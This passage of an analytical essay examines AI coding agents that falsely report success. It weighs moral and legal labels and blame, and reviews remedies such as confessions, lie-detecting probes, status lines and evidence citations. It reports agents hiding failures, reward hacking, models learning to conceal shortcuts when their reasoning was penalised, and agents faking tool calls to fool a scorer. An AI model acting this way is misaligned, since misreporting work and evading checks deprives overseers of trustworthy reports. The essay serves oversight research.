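The wording of reports might separate bullshit from deception. An indifferent agent should write the same thing after a failure as after a real success, while one that has learned to hide failures may not. Advani found that a program that counts words and phrases could distinguish false successes from real ones by the agent's closing message alone, with an AUC of about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen before. This result is hard to use as evidence against pure indifference, because Advani used the wording of the closing message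 to identify false successes in the first place. Masking the 30 most predictive terms made almost no difference on an easier version of the test, so those terms alone don't explain the result. But failed and successful attempts also tend to involve different requests, and the program may have detected those differences instead. The replay test avoids this problem because the request stays the same.

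## Who is to blame under each label

Suppose the programmer relies on the report "All 42 tests pass" and releases the software, which then deletes a customer's files. When the customer asks who is responsible, they may want to know whether the false report was the agent's own act, as a lie is the liar's, or only a fault in the agent. They may instead want to know whether anyone deserves blame, or who should explain what happened, restore the files and prevent a repeat. These questions can have different answers, just as parents may have to pay for a window their toddler broke even if nobody deserves blame.

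The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* explains how the philosopher Gary Watson separates two of these questions. An act is *attributable* to someone if it comes from their own values and so reveals something about what they stand for. Holding them *accountable* also means demanding better conduct and responding adversely when they fall short, which may be unfair. Susan Wolf had argued that someone whose values come from a traumatic childhood may be responsible for acting on them only in a superficial sense. An agent whose training rewarded false reports is an extreme version of this case, because the habit may be fully its own and still result from somebody else's choice of rewards.

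In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), Baum, Kiener and colleagues distinguish blame from *answerability*, the duty to explain and justify what happened. An answerable person can offer a justification, which denies that they did anything wrong, or an excuse, which admits the wrong but shows that blame would be unfair. They can be blamed only if they have neither. Answerability doesn't settle who must pay for the lost files.

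### Whether anyone is responsible at all

According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), Andreas Matthias coined the term *responsibility gap* in 2004 for harm caused by learning machines that nobody controls well enough to take the blame. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) describes a similar argument by Robert Sparrow, that the only candidates for responsibility are the developers, the user and the machine, and that none of them may be responsible. In the running example, the developers knew nothing about this test run, the programmer asked for an honest result, and the agent may not be something one can blame. Each person involved can blame somebody else or the system's complexity, which *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) calls "mutual deflection".

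*AUDITA* (2026) lists four such gaps: in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. It proposes to narrow the gaps in culpability and public accountability with certified records of what agents did. When an agent makes a false test report, a record of its actions usually exists already. Active responsibility may still be missing, because nobody thought it was their job to read the record.

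Baum and colleagues reply that people can be answerable for harm they could not have foreseen. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people are answerable only if they had a chance to respond to the reasons against what they did. Baum and colleagues accept this but argue that taking precautions beforehand also counts as responding to those reasons. The programmer could not have predicted this particular false report but could have required the agent to save the test output, which is enough to make the programmer answerable to the customer. The company that built the agent is also answerable if the agent failed to follow reasonable instructions. Each owes a full answer, because one's responsibility does not reduce the other's.

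This reply works well for the duty to explain. It helps less when a customer wants to know whom to resent, because everyone involved might have a good excuse. Sparrow's gap could then remain for blame, even though several people owe an explanation.

### If the report is a lie

The obvious person to blame for a lie is the liar. The programmer would resent a colleague who wrote down a plan to invent test results and then carried it out, as the agent does in D. P. F. Strawson argued in 1962 that resentment is a reaction to the quality of another person's will, such as its malice or indifference. An *excuse* shows that someone's will was better than it looked, for example because they injured us by accident. An *exemption* shows that we cannot reasonably demand better from someone, as with a young child. Strawson thought that we see exempt people as something "to be managed or handled or cured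 or trained". Developers already treat a misbehaving model this way when they retrain it.

Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that language models are always exempt. On this view, moral responsibility requires commitments that people recognize as their own, and these require thoughts that mean something to the thinker. A thermometer's reading means something only to the people who read it, and Keshet holds that the same is true of a model's output. Keshet also argues that a model doesn't choose when it gives different answers to the same prompt, because the software picks each word partly at random. For example, the agent in D might plan a false report in one run and admit the failure in the next.

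The point about randomness shows only that variation isn't evidence of choice. Keshet also argues that models trained on text never connect words to anything outside language. Like Tiehen's argument about causes, this is less convincing for agents that act and see the results. The argument about commitment is harder to answer, because an agent can write "I take full responsibility", but it is unclear what would make that commitment its own.

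John Fischer and Mark Ravizza instead hold that people are responsible if the process behind their action is their own and responds to reasons, including moral ones, in an understandable pattern. The o3 checkpoints that Højmark and colleagues tested adjusted their honesty to what they believed the grader rewarded, and a person who was honest only when it benefited them would be a poor example of moral competence. Still, their behavior suggests that some false reports could be attributable to the model without the model being accountable for them.

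As with lying, D is the best candidate, followed by A. In C, the report may be weak evidence of the agent's aims. In B, an agent that mistook "ok" for a pass would have an ordinary excuse even if models were fully responsible for what they do.

*Asymmetric Communication* rejects the search for the right inner capacities and holds that something has a place in moral practice because people give it one. On this view, people could start blaming models by common consent. But a community's habits of blame can be mistaken, as they would be if it blamed thermometers. Critics of Strawson have long made this objection.

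### If training rewarded the deception

People don't blame a *Photuris* firefly for deceiving its prey, or natural selection for favoring that behavior. Training is different because people choose the grader. If false claims of success scored well because the grader never checked the logs, the people who set up the grading rewarded false reporting, whether or not they intended to.

How much blame developers deserve depends on what they knew or could have found out. Early on, a developer might have said that nobody expected graders to reward invented test runs. That excuse has been weak since 2025, when Transluce published its examples and OpenAI said that rewarding models for tricking graders might cause deception. A developer who trains an agent the same way today needs a better excuse, such as having tried more careful graders and found that they made the agent worse at its work.

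Users may also have contributed by giving high ratings to cheerful reports. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that responsibility for AI agents may become so widely spread that it has little effect. Here, responsibility is less widely spread than it seems, because one company decided to train on the ratings, though thousands of people may have given them.

In A and C, the customer should question the developer. In B, they should also question whoever wrote a test tool that returns "ok" without any results. In D, the agent's written plan doesn't clear the developer of blame if similar plans earned high scores in training. It may even count against a developer that monitors chains of thought, since the monitor could have caught the plan.

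If the training tasks were too easy to teach the agent to report failures, its false report counts as an error. But a developer who could easily have included broken test tools in training, and did not, is nearly as much to blame for this error as for functional deception.

### Blame without knowledge

People can bullshit or make an honest error without knowing that what they say is false, but the two are judged very differently. English law drew a line between them in *Derry v Peek* (1889). An Act of Parliament allowed a Plymouth tramway company to use horses, and to use steam if the Board of Trade, a government department, consented. The directors' prospectus said the company had the right to use steam, without mentioning that it needed consent. Sir Henry Peek bought shares. The Board refused consent for most of the line, the company collapsed, and Peek sued the directors for deceit.

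He lost in the House of Lords, then the highest court. Lord Herschell concluded that fraud requires a false statement made knowingly, without belief in its truth, or recklessly, "careless whether it be true or false". He counted recklessness as a lack of belief, since people who don't care whether a statement is true have no real belief in it. But an honest belief isn't fraud, even if it was formed carelessly and on poor grounds, and the directors had thought that consent would follow as a matter of course once Parliament had passed the Act. Poor grounds can still be evidence that the belief was never real, and Herschell would have treated anyone who "shut his eyes to the facts" as a fraud.

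| Speaker's state of mind | Is it fraud? | Closest label | Variant it may fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the statement is false | Yes | Lie | D, and A if the agent still registers the error |
| Knows that they don't know | Yes | Bullshit | C, if the agent noticed that it had not checked |
| Believes the statement on poor grounds | No | Error | B, if the agent took "ok" for a pass |
| Has no belief and never considered the matter | Unclear | Bullshit | C, if the question never arose |

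The last row is difficult because Herschell's judgment supports both answers. He says that only an honest belief prevents a false statement from being fraudulent, and this agent has none. But he also interprets an earlier judge as speaking of people who are conscious of their ignorance, because otherwise the rule would cover innocent mistakes. The problem hardly arises with people because, as Herschell observes, anyone who makes a statement for others to act on knows they will assume the speaker believes it. An agent might write a test report without either believing it or being aware that readers will assume it does.

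So the rule allows blame without knowledge but still requires a state of mind. Under English law, that state of mind could not be the agent's, because an AI system has no legal personality. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) summarizes a statement by a taskforce of English lawyers that a chatbot's false statement could amount to deceit only if its developer or user intended the false output, or was reckless about its truth, and also intended somebody to believe it. Here the programmer is the person misled, so only the developer's state of mind could count. But the developer has no beliefs about this particular test run, and it is unclear whether indifference to a whole class of reports would be enough.

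The moral parallel is closer for what the company says about its agent. Hicks and colleagues' charge of hard bullshit applies to the designers if they made the system seem to care about the truth. A company that advertises that its agent "tests its own work", but has never checked whether it does, is like directors who issued a prospectus without ever reading the Act. The company is the speaker indifferent to the truth, so the charge doesn't depend on what the agent believes. It applies equally to all four variants, since the company made its claim before any of them happened.

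If the report is only an error, the remaining blame is for carelessness, which Herschell thought could deserve criticism without being fraud. The law firm Freshfields notes that negligence may lie less in an AI system's output than in human decisions about its design, testing and deployment. In B, the toolmaker could have made the tool return a count of passed tests, the developer could have taught the agent to ask for one, and the programmer could have opened the log. In A and C, the programmer only had to glance at the log, and so has a weaker excuse towards the customer. That doesn't excuse the company that sold the agent, particularly if it sold the agent as needing no supervision. Baum and colleagues cite tests in which agents reported finishing tasks that were incomplete, and argue that nobody should deploy an agent for high-risk work until people can properly oversee it.

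### Whether bullshit is worse than lying

Frankfurt held that bullshit is a greater enemy of the truth than lies are, because a liar at least responds to the facts. He also noticed that people usually tolerate bullshit more than lies, and left the reader to work out why.

One reason may be that people judge how a speaker treated them as well as the damage to the truth. An inspector who signs a safety certificate without looking at the boiler behaves badly, but one who sees a crack and signs anyway behaves worse, because they knew about the danger and could have warned somebody. By this standard, the report in D would be a more serious wrong than the one in C, if an agent could do wrong at all.

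Frankfurt's claim is more plausible as a claim about what people can find out. If one agent lies about every failed test run and another writes "All 42 tests pass" from habit after every session, the programmer gets the same reports from both. But the liar has the right answer, and better incentives or a well-chosen question might get the liar to reveal it. The habitual agent may have no answer to give, and if nobody else knows what happened, the truth can't be recovered.

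A log changes this comparison because it records what happened, whatever the agent knows. In C, the programmer can open the log and see that the agent ran no tests. Bullshit is then easy to correct. The liar may be more dangerous, because an agent that wants to hide a failure has a reason to fake a results file or to choose claims that the log can't refute. Frankfurt's claim therefore looks wrong for a simple report of an action, provided that somebody reads the log.

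It holds up better for claims such as "deployed and healthy", which may not be possible to check from a log. Such claims matter more in practice, because agents overstated success far more often than they misreported actions in Yang and colleagues' collection of false claims.

### What a model's apology is worth

When the programmer complains, the agent will probably apologize. Magnus and colleagues compare chatbot apologies with what the philosopher Nick Smith calls a *categorical apology*, the weightiest kind, which has twelve features. These include that the speaker acknowledges the facts, is the person responsible, feels regret and promises not to do it again. A recording that apologizes for keeping callers on hold is at the other extreme.

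An agent that apologises can give a fairly accurate account of what it did, because the transcript may still be in its context. It does badly at reform, because many chatbots keep nothing from one conversation to the next. Magnus and colleagues add that even if an agent later behaved better, this would not show that its apology had expressed a change of heart. *No One to Blame* (2026) mentions an agent that posted an apology and then continued.

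Magnus and colleagues argue that the make-believe Mallory describes does not work for apologies, because pretending that a chatbot's "I'm sorry" is an apology only adds to a story about the chatbot. By contrast, we may learn something about the tests if we pretend that "the tests failed" is an assertion. They accept that future systems could make their apologies informative by apologizing more for serious mistakes and refusing to apologize when they had made none.

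In one of their examples, a user asked DuckDuckGo's chatbot why it would not provide links to its sources, and it gave reasons to do with copyright and neutrality. When the user objected, it replied that it had no insight into the reasons for the policy and should not have made those claims. Withdrawing a false explanation is more useful than regret, and is valuable whether or not anyone is sorry. The programmer should likewise welcome the admission "I never ran the tests", check it against the log and ignore the remorse.

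A company can do more, because it has the standing to accept blame and the power to change the product. After the chatbot Grok praised Hitler in July 2025, its maker, xAI, issued a lengthy apology (Browning, 2026). Such an apology may be insincere, but people can hold the company to it. If the maker says nothing, the customer's only apology comes from the agent, which, unlike the others involved, can't restore the files.

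### Which words protect the makers

The best argument against calling models liars is that it gives companies a convenient culprit. The word suggests that the model is a separate individual who betrayed the company as well as the customer. The company can then express disappointment, retire the model and release the next one, while the people who chose the rewards escape blame. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) warns companies that arguing that their chatbots are third parties may not work as a defense. *No One to Blame* lists blame deflection and anthropomorphism, the treatment of software as human, among the obstacles to holding people accountable.

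The case against calling false reports mere defects is at least as strong. If training rewarded claims of success, a false report isn't a malfunction, and the company may have benefited from an agent that seemed to finish more of its work. Calling the report a defect makes it sound like bad luck, since all software has bugs. The word also suggests that the errors are as likely to make the product look worse as better. A company could publish an accurate overall error rate without mentioning that nearly all the errors make its product look better, or that they are most common where customers can't check, and customers who think of the errors as bugs would have no reason to ask about either.

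An opinion piece in Live Science accuses technology companies of describing AI text in court as a tool's output in some cases and as free speech in others. If that is right, banning either word would achieve little.

The danger in calling the model a liar is easier to avoid than the danger in calling its behaviour a "defect", though. Calling the model a liar doesn't clear its makers, because blaming one party doesn't reduce the blame on another. A sales manager who pays a bonus for every lie is no less guilty because the salesman is guilty too. People may still make this mistake, but pointing it out is enough to correct it. Somebody misled by the word "defect" may be reasoning well but lack information about how the false reports arose and whom they favour, and most of that information is in the company's training records.

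## Which remedies each label recommends, and how they have fared

A programmer who receives a false report needs the next one to be true, whoever is to blame. Each label implies a different source for the fault, and therefore a different remedy.

| Label | Where the fault lies | What to change | In the test example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | The agent knows the truth and withholds it | Detect the knowledge and reward candour | A probe flags the report before the programmer sees it |
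| Functional deception | False claims earn more than honest ones | Change the rewards and let the reader check | The grader reads the log and marks down invented passes |
| Bullshit | The results don't influence the report | Tie each claim to evidence | The report links to the test output |
| Error | The agent misses the failure | Make failures visible | The tool returns "0 of 42 tests ran" instead of "ok" |

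Companies and researchers have tried versions of all these remedies, usually without settling on a label first.

### Rewarding admissions of failure

In early testing, OpenAI found that its coding agent Codex often claimed to have finished impossible tasks, such as changing code that did not exist. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025), the company tried to stop this by training the model on tasks in which something essential, such as a key file, was missing. The training penalized the model for results that did not match its actions and rewarded it for correctly acknowledging what was missing or uncertain. On artificial test cases, the share in which the agent correctly said it could not complete the task rose from 0.15 to 0.85.

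The gain is large, and the training very probably caused it, since OpenAI compared the model before and after. But the test cases were the same kind as the training tasks, and OpenAI gives no figure for how often the trained agent gave up on tasks it could have finished.

OpenAI used the same idea for gpt-5-thinking, rewarding it for admitting that it could not do tasks with insurmountable obstacles, broken tools or missing information. The table adds a fourth test to the three comparisons with o3 mentioned earlier.

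| Test | Measure | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | Deceptive responses | 47% | 17% |
| Broken browsing tools | Deceptive responses | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about missing charts | Deceptive responses | 87% | 9% |
| AbstentionBench | Recall (higher is better) | 0.44 | 0.53 |

The improvement is large on the first three tests, which closely resemble the training tasks. It is much smaller on AbstentionBench, a benchmark from outside OpenAI that tests whether models decline to answer questions that have no proper answer. But declining such questions is a somewhat different skill from admitting failed work, and the two models differ in many ways besides this training.

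Tests by Guo and colleagues also suggest that the training worked unevenly. When they asked GPT-5 to download a file that did not exist, it admitted the problem in all 40 tasks, which they credit to OpenAI's training. When the file existed but the agent had no download tool, GPT-5 hid the failure in 72.5% of tasks. When it could not open an attached file, it hid the failure in 62.5% of tasks, more than twice the rate of the older GPT-4.1.

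The file reviews in OverclaimBench show the clearest limit of rewarding admissions of failure. The three GPT-5.6 models that Smyth and colleagues tested were released well after OpenAI began doing this. When they left files unopened, they still claimed a complete review 48.4% of the time, and 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were misleading, compared with 73% for the three Claude models by the published counts.

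These results show that the training was not enough, though it may still have helped, since nobody has tested a GPT-5.6 model without it. One likely reason it fell short is that OpenAI had rewarded its models for admitting that they *could not* do something, whereas these agents could have done the reviews and needed to admit that they *had not*. An agent might learn the first admission without learning the second, just as a student who readily says that a question is too hard may still hide that he skipped the reading.

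Smyth and colleagues doubt that any narrow correction will work while the rest of training rewards work that looks finished. They point out that training often gives one score to a whole attempt. If an agent repairs a fault and falsely reports testing the repair, a high score for the repair also reinforces the false report. Letting the grader read the transcript would not fully solve this, because the grader could still give the whole attempt a single score. The developer would also have to score the report separately.

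OpenAI now tests for deceptive behaviour before release under conditions closer to ordinary use. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes how the company took conversations typical of an earlier model's traffic, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and labelled the replies automatically. OpenAI uses the results mainly to catch large changes for the worse, and acknowledges that real conditions of use are hard to recreate.

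### Paying for the truth separately

In a second OpenAI method, the agent writes a separate report on its main answer. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that OpenAI trained to produce this report, called a *confession*, when a system message requests it. The confession lists every instruction the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty, and nothing in the confession affects the main answer's score.

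In one example, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. In its chain of thought, the model wrote that exact counts were hard to ensure and that it should approximate. It then printed "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, as if it had counted. In the confession, it wrote that it had not met the requirement and that the first sentence did not appear to have 12 words.

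In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Boaz Barak and three OpenAI colleagues compare the method to an anonymous tip line on which the culprit can turn itself in and still keep the proceeds. The incentive model from earlier shows why this matters. There, a false claim earned 1 if nobody checked it and lost *c* if somebody did, which happened with probability *q*, and an honest admission earned *r*. If an honest confession adds *h*, the comparison becomes

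(1 − *q*) − *qc* + *h* against *r* + *h*.

Because *h* appears on both sides, the agent has as much reason as before to make the false claim, but it now also has a reason to confess afterwards. Suppose instead that the developer used confessions as evidence and imposed the penalty *c* on every agent that confessed. Confessing to a false claim would then earn *h* − *c*, and staying silent would earn (1 − *q*) − *qc*. The agent would do better by confessing only if *h* were greater than (1 − *q*)(1 + *c*). With *c* = 1 and *q* = 0.2, *h* would have to exceed 1.6, more than the 1 that an unchecked false claim earns.

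OpenAI reports that in tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of cases on average. This is a share of all cases, including those where the model did nothing wrong. If it misbehaved in a quarter of all cases, for example, it failed to confess in about 18% of the cases where it misbehaved. OpenAI says most of these failures came from real confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model had not noticed.

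In another experiment, OpenAI used a weak grader for both the answer and the confession. The model learned to exploit the grader in its main answers, so their apparent accuracy rose while their true accuracy fell. Its confessions still became more honest, and by the end it admitted nearly every failure. OpenAI argues that telling the truth with evidence is easier than inventing a consistent story. That is plausible when the model gets no reward for using the confession to hide the answer's faults.

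OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and says that confessions reveal bad behaviour without preventing it. They may still be very useful to a programmer, since an agent could write "All 42 tests pass" and then confess that it ran none. But somebody has to request the confession and read it. An honest report lets users know that they need to keep looking, but it doesn't do the missing work. In OverclaimBench, agents that admitted leaving files unopened missed 76.8% of the faults that Smyth and colleagues had planted, compared with 58.2% for agents that falsely claimed a complete review.

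### Looking for what the agent knows

If an agent lies, it should contain evidence of what it knows, and a detector might find that evidence without the agent's cooperation. The MCAIR system of Xu and colleagues is the most direct attempt to do this for agents' reports. Its probe estimates at every step how likely the agent is to end with a false claim of completion. When the estimate passes 0.5, the system interrupts the agent and prompts it to check whether its progress rests on evidence it obtained, whether a tool failed, and whether it needs to disclose another source. The system runs a similar check before the final report, instructing the agent to replace unsupported claims with an honest statement of what it could not do.

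The table shows the percentage of runs that ended in a false claim of completion, with three different system prompts.

| System prompt | Gemma3-12B | Gemma3-12B with MCAIR | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B with MCAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the agent not to give up | 57.9 | 18.4 | 80.9 | 19.7 |
| Neutral | 57.9 | 19.3 | 73.6 | 16.4 |
| Asks for honesty about failures | 37.7 | 14.0 | 33.1 | 9.8 |

Xu and colleagues report an average reduction of 40.6%, but that figure is in percentage points. The relative reduction is between 63% and 78% in every row. Both sets of checks contributed. On Gemma3-12B, the rate was 17.2% with the full system, 30.7% without the checks during the task, and 35.7% without the final check.

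The results don't establish how much the probe contributed. Nobody asked the agents in the comparison runs to audit their work, so asking every agent the same questions might also have helped. In that case the remedy would work mostly by reminding agents at the right time, rather than by drawing on hidden knowledge. The probe would still save time by showing where to ask.

A detector of lies also has a more basic weakness, because people can deceive without saying anything false. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested for this weakness with 97 questions, each of which had an honest answer, a false one and a misleading one that was not false. For example, one question asked what industry the chip company Broadcom operates in, and the misleading answer was that it originally manufactured LEDs. Berger trained probes on three small models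 to tell true statements from false ones. Some probes were trained on single statements and others on the same statements as replies in a short dialogue. Berger then measured how often the probes flagged each type of answer.

| Model | Training material | False answers flagged | Misleading answers flagged | Honest answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Statements | 83.5% | 53.6% | 22.7% |
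| Llama-3.1-8B | Dialogues | 83.5% | 74.2% | 7.2% |
| Mistral-7B | Statements | 79.4% | 56.7% | 27.8% |
| Mistral-7B | Dialogues | 64.9% | 82.5% | 18.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Statements | 83.5% | 47.4% | 17.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Dialogues | 80.4% | 63.9% | 5.2% |

The probes trained on single statements missed about half of the misleading answers. Training on dialogues helped considerably, though on Mistral-7B it also made the probe worse at detecting outright falsehoods. The models in this test were given prepared answers and did not generate misleading ones themselves, so the rates may not carry over to agents.

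Even a perfect truth probe would not flag an agent that deletes its failing tests and truthfully reports that the rest pass. Berger suggests training probes to detect what the model represents its *reader* as believing. A detector could then flag such a report because the model represents the programmer as coming to a false belief by reading it. This would suit Thormann's account of strategic deception well, but it would miss an agent that doesn't represent its reader's beliefs at all.

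### Penalizing the plan

Google does not penalize a model's written plans to deceive during training, though doing so may seem natural when the agent writes its plan down, as in variant D. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains why. In one training run, a penalty for *reward hacking* (taking shortcuts, a form of specification gaming) had accidentally reached the model's written reasoning.

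Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. During training, the model's use of words associated with hacking fell by 61%, but signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run in which the model's reasoning was hidden from the grader, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change.

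If the number of shortcuts rose in line with the signs of hacking, shortcuts the model did not mention roughly quadrupled, while those it did mention fell by only about a tenth. Google was analysing a small run that did not contribute to any released model, and the shortcuts were not false reports. But the result applies directly to D, because training against the written plan could produce an agent that makes the same false report with nothing incriminating in its chain of thought. Its transcript would look like A or C, and an observer who relied on it would conclude that the agent had stopped lying and become careless.

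Models' limited control over their own reasoning offers some protection, but perhaps not much. OpenAI found that GPT-5.4 Thinking could follow instructions about how to write its chain of thought only 0.3% of the time when the chain was 10,000 characters long. According to Cheng, Gemini models generally have more of this control than OpenAI's. Google's accident also shows that training can teach a model to leave things out, even if the model would struggle to do so on request.

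### Giving failure a name

Labeling a false report an error suggests an easier remedy, which is making sure the agent notices failures and knows how to respond. Sethi and colleagues examined the standard system prompts of nine *agent frameworks*, software packages developers use to build agents. None specified what the model should do when a tool returned an error or an unusable result.

The researchers then added a short instruction to their own prompt that required the model to write a line before answering, giving the retrieval status as OK or FAILED. The model had to choose FAILED whenever the tool had not returned a usable value. Dishonest answers by Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 97 of 688 (14.10%) to 6 (0.87%). Two versions of an instruction that only told the model to verify the tool's reply helped less, leaving 6.54% and 4.51% of answers dishonest.

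The status line also reduced dishonest answers when the researchers added it to the standard prompts of three frameworks:

| Framework | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | 28.29% | 6.09% |
| LlamaIndex | 13.41% | 3.56% |
| smolagents | 12.06% | 5.81% |

Sethi and colleagues conclude that the line works because it names a state the model may be in besides having an answer. That is reasonable, but their instruction also listed examples of unusable replies, including redacted placeholders and unreadable text, which were among the failures in the benchmark. A model that had mistaken "[REDACTED]" for an account balance may have learned from the list that it was not one. Offering the choice of OK or FAILED without the examples could separate the two explanations.

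A program can also read the status line, so a developer could automatically reject any answer that lacks it. The model fabricated a value in nearly half of the answers without the line. When it declared FAILED, the rest of its answer was honest more than 99% of the time, though some answers correctly declared a failure and then gave a false reason for it.

The researchers tried this remedy on only one model. Every tool call in their benchmark also failed, so the results don't show how often the model would wrongly declare failure when a tool had worked. They also propose correcting the tools, by converting an "ok" reply that contains nothing usable into a clear error before the agent reads it. Their model almost never answered dishonestly after a clear error, so this ought to work well for variant B.

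It would do less for agents like those Guo and colleagues tested, which often left clear errors out of their answers. They told three of these agents not to guess or simulate results and to report anything unusual promptly. The share of answers that hid the problem fell from 63.8% to 25.0% for a DeepSeek model, from 83.3% to 50.0% for Kimi K2 and from 77.5% to 30.0% for GLM-4.5. They call the reductions limited, which understates them, since two of the three rates fell by more than half. Yet a programmer can't rely on the reports of an agent that still hides a quarter to a half of its failures after an explicit request for honesty.

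Guo and colleagues also tried removing the second step from tasks that asked the agent to download a file and then do something with it. All three agents then admitted failed downloads more often, perhaps because they had nothing else to report, but two also became slightly more likely to write a fake file.

### Tying claims to evidence

The obvious remedy for bullshit is to stop accepting statements on trust. OpenAI trained Codex to cite its actions, with links to the files it changed and the terminal commands it ran. If Codex reports that the tests passed, the user should be able to click through to the output. In C there is no test output to cite, so the claim of 42 passes would visibly lack a citation. In A the link would lead to an error, and in B to the word "ok".

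OpenAI does not report how often the citations support the claims. An agent can add a link as carelessly as it writes a sentence, and a reader who never clicks it only feels more secure. Software could do part of the checking by rejecting any claim about tests that lacks a link to a test run. It could also insert the test results itself, so that the agent never has to describe them.

The evidence must come from a source the agent can't edit. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, into an incident in which agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. The agents expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts and tested ways to tamper with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of fake tool calls. An agent indifferent to the truth of its report would have no reason to do this.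 Requiring evidence therefore works best against bullshit and may lead a determined deceiver to forge the evidence.

### Whether a successful remedy confirms the label

The success of a remedy does not show why an agent made false reports, because several of these remedies can work on reports with different causes, just as aspirin relieves many kinds of headache. Rewarding honesty may help even if the agent was not lying, and clearer error messages may help even if it was not confused.

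Rewarding admissions, for example, could reduce false reports for any of three reasons. If false claims used to score better than honest ones, the new rewards reverse the incentive, as the functional view recommends. If the agent had never met an impossible task in training and had simply learned to end with good news, the new tasks teach it to report failure, as the error view recommends. If it had been writing reports without consulting the results, it now has a reason to consult them. Codex's improvement from 0.15 to 0.85 would be expected in all three cases.

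The status line is a little more informative. It could help an agent that had overlooked the failure, one that had not bothered to look, or one that had learned that only an answer would be accepted, but a liar could defeat it by writing OK. Since the line removed nearly all the dishonest answers, few of them can have come from an agent set on hiding the failure. This is stronger evidence against the lying label than for either of the others, and it applies only to the kind of failure in that benchmark.

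Confessions are weaker evidence of lying than they seem, because the agent may not have known that its claim was false until it was asked to confess. The request makes the model go through its instructions one by one and check its answer against each. One could test this explanation by asking for the same itemized check before the main report. If the report then became accurate, the agent had probably not checked its work earlier. If the agent still claimed 42 passes and later confessed that there had been none, ignorance would no longer explain the claim.

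Remedies are most useful for diagnosis when they change either the agent's information or its incentives, but not both. Replacing "ok" with a clear error message gives the agent better information without changing its incentives. Truthfully telling it that a person will read the log changes its incentives but adds no information about the tests. If only the clear error message stops the false reports, they were probably mistakes. If only telling the agent about the reader stops them, it already had the information it needed. Most remedies tried so far change both. MCAIR's questions, for example, point to possible failures and also reveal that something is checking the agent's work.

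Why a remedy works affects where it will stop working, even if developers can use it without knowing the reason. If training on impossible tasks had taught OpenAI's models to look for every kind of failure, they should have improved on long file reviews too. The GPT-5.6 results suggest that the training taught them something narrower, although a skipped file is also harder to notice than a missing one.
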